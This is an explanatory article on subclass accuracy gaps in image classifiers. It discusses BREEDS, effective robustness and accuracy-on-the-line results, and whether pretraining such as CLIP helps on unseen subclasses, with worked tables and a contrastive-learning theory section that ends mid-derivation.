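# Does large-scale pretraining close accuracy gaps between subclasses?

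## Subclasses, missing subclasses and the gap before large-scale pretraining

A subclass accuracy gap is a difference in how often a classifier gives the right broad label to the different subclasses that label covers. Suppose a program is trained to label photographs as "dog", "cat" or "bird", and its training photographs of dogs show only poodles and terriers. The right label for a Dalmatian is still "dog", but the program may mislabel it because no training example tied "dog" to a white coat with black spots. The example comes from *BREEDS* (2021), by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, which introduced a widely used test of the problem.

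Many practitioners now start from a foundation model instead of training an image classifier from scratch. A foundation model has already been trained on a large and broad collection of data, often hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. Such a collection almost certainly includes Dalmatians, so pretraining might close the gap without further work. How much it does depends on the kind of gap, and the literature uses similar terms for rather different failures.

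A superclass is the broad label that the model must predict, such as "dog". Its subclasses are the narrower groups within it, such as poodles, terriers and Dalmatians. In a subpopulation shift, the labels stay the same between training and use, but which subclasses appear, or how often they appear, changes.

### Unseen, rare, or just unevenly handled

A framework from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, is a good way of keeping the cases apart. They treat an image x as the product of core features, which settle the label y (whatever makes a dog a dog), and an attribute a, which can vary within the label (here, the breed). Bayes' theorem then splits the classifier's job into three factors:

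P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor measures how strongly the core features point to the label, and P(y) is how common the label is. Subclasses reduce accuracy through the middle factor. The split is an idealisation, more so for breeds than for backgrounds, since a Dalmatian's coat and muzzle are part of what makes it look like a dog. But it shows why a missing subclass and a scarce one are different problems.

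With an unseen subclass, P(a | y, core) is zero in the training data and above zero in use. If the attribute never occurred under any label, the middle factor is 0/0. The labelled data then contain no information about the attribute, and the classifier must rely on the core features. Collecting more images of a subclass already in the data, such as poodles, may help the classifier learn those features, but reweighting existing examples cannot add a missing subclass, such as Dalmatians.

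A rare subclass appears in training, but much less often than its siblings, and the model predicts its label with less confidence. Bias is a related problem. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds on land and water backgrounds, the background mostly matches the type of bird, and the smallest combination of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model can do well on average by relying on the background. The natural measure here is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subclass or group where the model does worst. Training for it means choosing the classifier f that minimises the largest expected loss across groups, max over g of E[loss(y, f(x))], instead of the average loss.

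Accuracy can also differ across subclasses when there is no labelled training set. Some models classify images using only the name of the label, and such a model might recognise nearly every brown bear as a "bear" but many fewer polar bears. The gap must then come from the pretraining data or from how well the word "bear" fits the pictures.

The separation matters in practice because methods that help with some of these problems do little for others. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. Without information about the groups, the methods raised worst-group accuracy when the problem was spurious correlation or class imbalance, but did little for rare or unseen attributes.

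A model can have any of these failures and still score well on average. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognised subsets on which a model may do badly despite a good overall score. Their best-known case is pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. An existing model had an AUC of 0.87 on this condition (the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). A radiologist marked which patients in the test images had a chest drain, and the AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. Because 80% of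 the positive test cases had drains, the overall AUC gave little sign of this gap.

A model can also fail on a subclass that is common in the training data because its labels are poor. In the same group's study of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, more than fractures or surgical hardware, yet the model's AUC was 0.76 on this subclass and 0.91 overall. The signs are subtle, and only 60% of these cases had originally been labelled "abnormal". Medical imaging papers still use the term in the same sense, including *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which adds that the patient data available to developers often do not match the subsets on which models fail.

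### Measuring the gap with BREEDS

Measuring accuracy on unseen subclasses requires knowing which subclasses the model trained on. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built such a test by hand, using classes from outside the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those extra classes later stopped being publicly available. Santurkar and colleagues devised a method that uses only the standard thousand classes.

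ImageNet's classes are entries in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which "sloth bear" is below "bear". The BREEDS procedure picks a level of the hierarchy, treats each entry at that level as a superclass, and randomly draws the same number of ImageNet classes from below each one. Half of these subclasses go to the source side and half to the target side. The model trains on source images and learns to predict only the superclass. It is then tested on new images from both sides, and the subclass gap is its source accuracy minus its target accuracy. Both sides come from ImageNet, so the way people gathered the photographs does not change along with the subclasses. WordNet first needed a lot of manual correction because it groups things by meaning rather than appearance, so that "umbrella" and "roof" are together as coverings.

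In Living-17, the task with 17 kinds of animal, the model learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, and the test is on brown bears and polar bears (ImageNet's name for the latter is "ice bear"). Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from random starting weights on each of four tasks:

| Task | Source subclasses per superclass | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Subclass gap (points) |
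|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 |
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

These figures are from the paper as published at the 2021 ICLR conference. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a different source accuracy for Living-17 in its text, 89.3. Its results table has 92.4, and 89.3 is the figure for Entity-30, so the number in the text looks like a slip rather than a separate result.

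The gaps are very large. A model that is wrong about one animal in thirteen on familiar subclasses is wrong about two in five on unfamiliar ones. The gap is smallest on Entity-13, where the model has ten source subclasses to learn each superclass from. Variety in the labelled data can't fully explain the differences between benchmarks, though, because Entity-30 has twice as many source subclasses per superclass as Living-17 and a bigger gap. The superclasses themselves probably explain some of this. Under "fruit", Entity-30 has strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples on the source side, and buckeyes, corn, ears of corn and acorns on the target side. Given those source examples, failing to classify an acorn as a fruit is an understandable error. Living-17 has less of this problem, so it is a cleaner measure of the gap.

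Newer networks still have a large accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained several designs from scratch on their own version of Living-17. A ResNet-50 scored 89.2% on seen subclasses and 56.8% on unseen ones. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional design from 2022, scored 89.4% and 57.3%, and a vision transformer did worse on both, with 79.8% and 42.5%. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 32 points lower on unseen subclasses, but its average confidence fell by only 9 points, from 93.4% to 84.4%. When Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted images of seen subclasses until accuracy dropped by the same amount, confidence fell by 19 points. Confidence scores would therefore give a user rather little warning of an unseen subclass, and less than they would give of a corrupted image.

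The same study has better evidence on subclass variety than its four BREEDS tasks. On a dataset of plants and animals with 25 biological orders as superclasses and 3,427 training species, the gap was only 7 to 13 points. However, accuracy on the seen species was also lower than on BREEDS, which left less room for a drop on unseen ones. A more informative experiment held the number of training images per superclass fixed and raised the number of subclasses from one to four. The excess miscalibration on unseen subclasses (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, minus the same mismatch on seen subclasses) shrank from 31 points to 23.

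The training method also affects the gap. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies classifiers that learn to generate images for each label and then choose the label that best explains a new image. Trained from scratch on the same tasks, they have higher target accuracy than the BREEDS baselines at equal source accuracy (effective robustness). This advantage is much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The table above therefore shows the results of ordinary training, and the gap need not be 34 points for every model without pretraining.

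### Where the failure sits

A network like ResNet-50 has two parts. Nearly all of its layers turn an image into a long list of numbers, called features. The last layer, which is linear, computes a score for each label from a weighted sum of the features. When the network misses a polar bear, the error could come from either part.

Santurkar and colleagues tested this by freezing everything except the last layer and retraining that layer on labelled target images. On Living-17, target accuracy rose from 58.2 to 86.0, closing about four fifths of the gap. Even though the network had never trained on polar bears, its features were evidently good enough, in most cases, for a linear rule to identify them as bears. The rule it had learned from sloth bears and black bears was the wrong one for polar bears. The features also seem to lack something, since 6.4 points of the gap remained after retraining.

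The retrained layer had labelled examples of the previously unseen subclasses, so some of the improvement is ordinary learning from new data. The experiment shows that a better last layer exists for these features, but not how to find it from source labels alone.

Santurkar and colleagues also used human annotators to check whether the task is reasonable. They showed the annotators source images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort further images into the two groups. The annotators' accuracy did not change significantly between source and target subclasses, while the models' accuracy dropped. This rules out the idea that the target images are simply bizarre. But the annotators chose between only two superclasses, so they could be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model on Living-17 has 17 options. Most random pairs are also easy to tell apart. An annotator can separate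 acorns from snakes without deciding whether an acorn is a fruit, but has to decide that to separate acorns from vegetables. Human accuracy could well be lower on the full 17-way or 30-way task, and we can't tell from the pairwise study by how much.

The annotators also differed from the models in what they had seen before the task. A person who looks at a few pictures of black bears and then recognises a polar bear has already seen polar bears in books, in zoos and on television, so the subclass is new only to the task. The ResNet-50 had seen only the source images.

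### Pretraining, and "unseen" in which data

Pretraining gives a model something like that earlier acquaintance. Developers first train it on a large dataset with a general objective, then apply it to a particular task. The pretraining data may have human labels, captions, or neither.

CLIP is the model that appears most often in this literature. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without a fixed set of categories. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both output lists of numbers of the same length. Each training batch contains 32,768 pairs. For every image in the batch, the objective rewards a high similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) with the image's own caption and a low similarity with all the other captions.

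There are three common ways of putting such a model to work:

- Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples of the task. The user writes out the class names, typically in a phrase such as "A photo of a dog.", the text network turns each phrase into numbers, and the model picks the class whose numbers lie closest to those of the image. In this way the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet's thousand classes without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.
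- A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen and fits only a new last layer on labelled data. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues, the classifier is f(x) = vᵀg(x), where g(x) stands for the features and v for the last layer, and training changes v alone.
- Fine-tuning starts from the same place but continues to train all the weights, so that both v and g change.

A linear probe works the same way as the last-layer retraining in BREEDS, but its features and labels come from different data. The retraining used features learned from source images and labels from target subclasses. A linear probe of a pretrained model on BREEDS uses features learned from the pretraining data and labels from source subclasses only, which keeps the target subclasses out of the labelled data, as the test requires.

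The target subclasses may still appear in the pretraining data. For their main Living-17 experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a network pretrained on the ImageNet photographs without their labels. The network had therefore processed hundreds of pictures of polar bears before the task began, though never with the word "bear" attached. A linear probe on its features then scored 82.2% on the target subclasses. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered data by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, including every WordNet entry. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so the search terms included the name of every BREEDS subclass, source or target. Each query was limited to 20,000 pairs but had no minimum, so the number of pictures collected for any given subclass can't be inferred from the list.

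A control experiment by Su and colleagues suggests what happens when the pretraining data also lack the target subclasses. In their largest task, the seen subclasses all belong to the standard thousand ImageNet classes, and the unseen ones lie outside it. They replaced the network trained from scratch with a frozen one pretrained on the standard thousand. Miscalibration decreased, but the accuracy gap of about 30 points barely changed. The two studies differ in their data and in the kind of pretraining, so comparing them proves little about the cause. The comparison does show how much can depend on whether the pretraining data include the subclass, which the phrase "unseen subclass" doesn't specify. The phrase means that a subclass is absent from the labelled data for the task, but the same subclass may be common in the pretraining data.

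## Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A pretrained model may recognise more polar bears than a model trained from scratch because it is a better classifier overall. Among the networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch on BREEDS, those with higher source accuracy tended to have higher target accuracy, and usually kept a larger share of their accuracy when the subclasses changed. Anything that improves a model in general, such as a better architecture, can therefore raise its accuracy on unseen subclasses. We can't tell from target accuracy alone whether pretraining has any benefit beyond this general improvement.

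The drop in accuracy between two test sets isn't enough to judge whether a model is unusually robust either. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared two imaginary models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both test sets but loses 14 points to the shift, against 5 for the first. To judge whether either is unusually robust, we need to know how much models with the same standard accuracy normally lose. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which compares a model with that norm.

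### The shifted ImageNet test sets

Much of the work on effective robustness takes ImageNet's own test images as the standard set and one of these as the shifted set:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the thousand ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 of the classes, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons.
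- ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes, which its makers kept only if a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

Unlike BREEDS, these test sets keep the same classes and change the images, so a model's robustness to sketches is at best indirect evidence about its accuracy on a subclass such as polar bears.

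### From two accuracies to one number

The method has four steps:

1. Train many models from scratch on the same data, with different architectures and settings, and measure each one's accuracy on both test sets.
2. Apply the probit transform to every accuracy. This is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.
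3. Fit a straight line that predicts the transformed shifted accuracy from the transformed standard accuracy.
4. Use the line to predict the shifted accuracy of the model of interest, convert the prediction back to a percentage, and subtract it from the accuracy the model actually reached.

With acc₁ for standard accuracy, acc₂ for shifted accuracy, and a and b for the intercept and slope of the line, the baseline β and the effective robustness ρ of a model f are:

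β(x) = Φ(a + b · Φ⁻¹(x))

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model with ρ = 0 does as well on the shifted set as an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. The transform is used because equal gains in accuracy are not equally hard. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths. Taori and colleagues used the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), but later papers mostly use the probit, which has a similar shape.

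A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also defined relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings to a given model. One of their tests scored classifiers on the worst frame among neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points. Their accuracy on the hard frames was higher than the line predicted, but their standard accuracy was so low that ordinary models still did better on those frames.

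### How well the line holds

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to the 78 models trained in the ordinary way on the standard training set. The fit was nearly perfect on ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and close on ObjectNet (0.95). On ImageNet-A, the data points form a bend because of how its makers filtered the dataset. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A.

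Most techniques designed to add robustness left models on or near the line. The main exception was training on much more data, but the benefit on ImageNet-V2 was small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, several trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.2 points below. Later results on this test set were similar. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models and found none more than 1.8 points above the line. On ImageNet-R, some models with extra data were as much as 29.1 points above it. Taori and colleagues warned that nobody outside the companies knew how many paintings and cartoons those data contained. The same problem arises when nobody knows how many polar bears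 a pretraining set contains.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) extended the finding well beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 trained models. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained over 99% of the variance on two newly collected test sets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Varying the training data from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 images moved models along the line but not off it. By this measure, more data of the same kind makes a model more accurate but not more robust.

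Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets in all three tasks, but it improved effective robustness in only one. On CIFAR-10 and on FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, so their effective robustness was about zero. On iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, the pretrained models followed a different and better line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, and help less with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

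Their paper also contains a simple case in which the line follows from a calculation. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, whose inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions around yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖), so its probit accuracy is simply θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖. Now let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one and β is here just a number, and replace σ with γσ. Substituting these gives:

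Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖)

The first term on the right is a line with slope α/γ. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the training data carry no information about Δ, this cosine is typically around 1/√d, which is close to zero in high dimensions, so every classifier falls near the same line. Pretraining data may carry such information, which lets the weights point partly along Δ and puts the classifier above the line. For example, if a classifier's labelled bears are all brown or black, pictures of polar bears in the pretraining data would provide this information. This toy model gives one reason why pretraining might help with one shift but not another.

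### A worked example on Entity-30

Santurkar and colleagues trained the three ResNets in the table from scratch on Entity-30, and the pretrained linear probe comes from Kumar and colleagues.

| Model | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Φ⁻¹(source) | Φ⁻¹(target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.9 | 50.0 | 1.170 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-34 | 88.8 | 51.7 | 1.216 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 1.243 | 0.030 |
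| Pretrained linear probe | 90.6 | 63.2 | 1.317 | 0.337 |

A least-squares fit to the three ResNets has a slope of 0.470 and an intercept of −0.544. For the probe, the line predicts a target accuracy of −0.544 + 0.470 × 1.317 = 0.075 on the probit scale, or 53.0%. The probe's effective robustness is therefore 63.2 − 53.0 = 10.2 points. Its target accuracy is 12 points above the ResNet-50's, and according to the line, the probe's higher source accuracy accounts for less than 2 of those points.

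The line depends heavily on each of the three models because their source accuracies span only 1.4 percentage points, and the probe lies outside that range. The ResNet-50 has higher source accuracy than the ResNet-34 but lower target accuracy. That could well be chance, since with about 6,000 target images each target accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The probe's effective robustness is 7.8 points if the line is fitted without the ResNet-50, which makes it steeper, and 13.4 points if it is fitted without the ResNet-18, which makes it slope downwards.

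Fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept instead gives a predicted accuracy of 55.2% and an effective robustness of 8.0 points. A slope near 1 is plausible for this kind of shift. On the Living-17 task of Su and colleagues, where a vision transformer was much less accurate than a ResNet-50, the line through those two models has a slope of about 0.9. Two models on another benchmark are weak evidence, but they suggest that 0.47 is too shallow. The Entity-30 results suggest an effective robustness of roughly 8 to 10 points, and it is positive with either slope.

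### Curves, and lines that slope the wrong way

Effective robustness assumes a linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift, which some shifts don't produce. Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. For a shift like this, standard accuracy is almost no use for predicting accuracy under shift, so a model's distance from the prediction is nearly meaningless.

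In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied rare and biased subclasses by training 500 models on each of several datasets made up of a majority group and a minority group. In the main set-up, the majority group supplied 90% of the training images, and the shifted test set was split equally between the groups. If M is accuracy on the majority group and m is accuracy on the minority group, standard accuracy is 0.9M + 0.1m and shifted accuracy is 0.5M + 0.5m. When they plotted m against M, the models lay along a curve that they call a moon shape.

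The probit transform straightened the curve for datasets in which the minority was only rare, but not for Waterbirds and two other datasets with a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature such as the background goes with the label in training but has nothing to do with it. To test whether the correlation was responsible, Liang and colleagues strengthened it while keeping the number of training images and the sizes of both groups fixed, and the curve bent further. In part of its range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. If M rises by 1 point while m falls by 2, standard accuracy rises by 0.7 points and shifted accuracy falls by 0.5.

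A straight baseline on such data would give some ordinary models positive effective robustness and others negative, depending on where they lie on the curve. A pretrained model that is more accurate than all the others is especially hard to judge, because the line has to be extended into a range where the curve may bend. The finding is less of a problem for results on unseen subclasses, because Liang and colleagues list BREEDS among the shifts for which earlier work had found linear trends.

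The relation can also be negative across the whole set of models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of ten networks with different random seeds and for different lengths of time. Within a single network, longer training tended to raise accuracy at the original hospitals and lower it at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. When they instead pooled the ten networks and kept only one training length, the pattern disappeared, and models with similar accuracy at the original hospitals differed widely at the new one, much as an earlier study had reported.

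They found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. They argue that others had missed them because a collection of standard architectures, each trained to completion, covers only a small part of the possible combinations of the two accuracies. The baseline in step 1 of the method therefore depends on which models somebody chose to train, and a different selection could produce a different line. On a dataset with an inverse correlation, anyone who picks a model by its source accuracy will also pass over the models that do best after the shift.

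Label errors can make standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels they had tied to geographic region. When they corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks had memorised every wrong one, networks with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with noisy labels when training stopped before full memorisation.

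The mechanism is that a network needs some feature to tell a mislabelled image apart from its neighbours, and it uses irrelevant ones. Their theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier that puts weight on n irrelevant features. Each of these weights has a size between τ and M. The shift moves the features with spread σ, and γ measures how strongly its average push goes against the weights. If C is the largest margin by which the classifier gets a point right, and C is no more than nτγ, then the shift flips a correctly classified positive point with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where:

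Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

More irrelevant features mean a larger Γ and more errors after the shift. A larger training set can make this worse, because at a fixed error rate it contains more wrong labels to memorise. Web data are noisy too, so scale alone may not bring robustness. But the experiments use an extreme noise level of 0.5 and add the noise to the fine-tuning labels, so they don't show that noisy captions in pretraining have the same effect.

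One objection is that a clean line may indicate an unsuitable test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift can reveal whether a model relies on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, standard and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks have one, so by this argument they are poor tests of such reliance. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen links this to a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

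The argument matters here because researchers compute effective robustness mainly where the linear fit is strong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, restricted their study to such shifts. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, that choice tends to leave out the shifts on which biased models fail worst. It doesn't leave out all of them, though. In one shift that Cohen-Wang and colleagues constructed, a colour tint correlated with the label in training but not afterwards, and the linear relationship still held across the training stages of a single model. The objection has less force for unseen subclasses, since a model can fail on polar bears without learning any misleading cue.

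Average accuracy can also hide failures on parts of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted images. A search like this would probably find some groups in any large test set, so their size is stronger evidence than their existence. BREEDS target accuracy is an average over dozens of subclasses, so it can follow a linear trend closely even if better models do worse on a few of them.

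### Which data should the reference test set match?

Effective robustness compares models that are equally accurate on a reference test set. The comparison makes most sense when all the models were trained on data similar to that test set. It makes less sense with pretraining, which Miller and colleagues acknowledged makes the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data less clear. They kept the task's own training distribution as the reference.

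Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test set can change the conclusion about CLIP. Suppose a CLIP model and an ImageNet-trained model are equally accurate on sketches. The ImageNet model will usually be more accurate on ImageNet photographs because it was trained on similar images. If those photographs are the reference, the baseline predicts lower sketch accuracy for CLIP, so CLIP looks more robust. If the reference is a test set of captioned web images like CLIP's training data, CLIP will usually have the higher reference accuracy, and the ImageNet model can look more robust. Shi and colleagues proposed predicting accuracy under distribution shift from accuracy on both reference sets at once, and under this measure much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like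 models disappeared.

The choice of baseline models also affects measured effective robustness. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reproduced the two iWildCam lines, one for models trained from scratch and a better one for models pretrained on ImageNet. They measured pretrained models against the ImageNet line during fine-tuning and found effective robustness close to zero. The same models are clearly robust when measured against the line for models trained from scratch. An effective robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the reference test set and which models define the line.

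In the Entity-30 example, the 8 to 10 points are therefore the gap between a pretrained network and networks trained only on the labelled source images. They are a fair estimate of what pretraining and probing together add at a given source accuracy, but they don't separate the effect of better general features from that of earlier exposure to the target subclasses.

### Three measures, three winners

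Studies in this literature commonly report the subclass gap, effective robustness and worst-group accuracy, which can rank the same models differently. The next table gives accuracies for three invented models on a single Living-17 class, "bear", which has two equally common target subclasses. The baseline is a line with slope 1 through the published ResNet-50 result (92.4% source, 58.2% target).

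| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy (%) | 85 | 97 | 95 |
| Brown bears (%) | 74 | 98 | 72 |
| Polar bears (%) | 56 | 62 | 70 |
| Target accuracy (%) | 65 | 80 | 71 |
| Subclass gap (points) | 20 | 17 | 24 |
| Effective robustness (points) | 22.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Worst-subclass accuracy (%) | 56 | 62 | 70 |

Model A has by far the highest effective robustness, because an ordinary model with 85% source accuracy would reach only 42.5% on the target. But it is the least accurate of the three on the target as a whole and on polar bears. Model B has the smallest gap and the best average, but it misses nearly two in five polar bears. Model C has the largest gap and the lowest effective robustness, but someone who needs every kind of bear recognised would choose it.

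The real Entity-30 results contain a small disagreement of the same sort. The ResNet-50 is 1.2 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 on unseen subclasses, but its subclass gap is 0.2 points wider because its source accuracy is higher by an even larger margin. A gap can also shrink without any improvement, if a model gets worse on familiar subclasses.

Worst-group accuracy needs no baseline, but it doesn't show whether a gain came from robustness or from general improvement. Researchers can combine it with effective robustness by plotting it against standard accuracy. Miller and colleagues did this for the FMoW satellite images, using accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, and the points still fell close to a line. Fine-tuned pretrained models were on the line too, so their gains in the worst region were about as large as their higher standard accuracy predicted.

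## Why pretrained features can carry a label to an unseen subclass

Kumar and colleagues' linear probe did well on the target subclasses of Living-17, even though the training data included no labeled examples of those subclasses. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a classifier can succeed without such examples.

The running example is a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats. Its labelled images show only Brittanys (a breed of gun dog) and Persian cats. Bulldogs and tabby cats appear in the pretraining data without labels, and the classifier must classify them correctly at test time.

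### Linking images by their crops

Contrastive learning uses positive pairs, which are two images that should end up with similar features. The usual way to make a pair is to alter one photograph twice, with random cropping, colour changes and blurring. The possible altered images are the vertices of the positive-pair graph. The edge between images x and x′ has weight w(x, x′), the probability of drawing them together as a positive pair.

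Two crops of one bulldog often form a pair, so links within a breed are strong. Links between breeds exist because the alterations are drastic. Some crops keep only 8% of the photograph, and a patch of white fur could come from a bulldog or a Brittany. The expansion from a set of images A to a set B measures how strong such links are, as the share of A's total edge weight that goes to B:

φ(A, B) = w(A, B) / w(A)

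Pretraining then looks for features f(x) that minimise this loss:

L(f) = E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + σ‖E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] − I‖²

The first term pulls the features of a positive pair (x and x⁺) together. The second, with strength σ, stops the network from giving every image the same features. The best solution's features come from the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix, so images with strong links, direct or indirect, get similar features.

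Earlier theory had used this to explain linear separability, where a linear classifier can tell the four breeds apart if it has labels for all four. HaoChen and colleagues wanted to explain a stronger property, linear transferability. Here a linear classifier trained only to separate Brittanys from Persians must also classify bulldogs as dogs and tabbies as cats.

### A graph with four clusters

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, solved a four-vertex graph exactly, using sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. The same calculation works for the four breeds if each breed is a single vertex. Suppose that each breed's links divide up as follows, out of 1,000:

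| | Brittany | Persian | Bulldog | Tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittany | 980 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Persian | 8 | 980 | 1 | 11 |
| Bulldog | 11 | 1 | 980 | 8 |
| Tabby | 1 | 11 | 8 | 980 |

Bulldogs have 11 links with Brittanys and only 1 with Persians. Now suppose instead that bulldogs look more like Persians (both have flat faces) and tabbies more like Brittanys, so that the 11s and 1s change places. The eigenvectors are the same in both cases, but their eigenvalues are not:

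| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue, first case | Eigenvalue, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same value for all) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dogs from cats | 0.982 | 0.962 |
| Labelled breeds from unlabelled breeds | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Brittanys and tabbies from Persians and bulldogs | 0.962 | 0.982 |

A network with room for three features keeps the three largest. In the first case, it keeps the dog–cat direction and the labelled–unlabelled direction, and the four breeds lie at the corners of a square. Brittanys and Persians differ only along the dog–cat direction, so a linear classifier trained on them uses only that direction and also classifies bulldogs and tabbies correctly.

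In the second case, the network drops the dog–cat direction. The four breeds still sit at the corners of a square and are as easy to tell apart as before, but bulldogs and tabbies have swapped corners. The same procedure now labels every bulldog "cat" and every tabby "dog", so target accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

Having only one subclass that resembles the wrong class is probably more common in practice. Suppose this is true of bulldogs, and the network has enough features to reproduce the graph exactly. A classifier that compares an image with the average features of each labelled class then compares the image's links to the two labelled breeds. Bulldogs have 1 link with Brittanys and 11 with Persians, so the classifier labels them as cats. It still labels tabbies correctly, so target accuracy is 50%.

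### The condition and the bound

Let Sᵢ be the source cluster of class i and Tᵢ its target cluster. The key assumption is that each target cluster has stronger links to the source cluster of its own class than to those of other classes:

φ(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) > φ(Tᵢ, Sⱼ) for every j ≠ i

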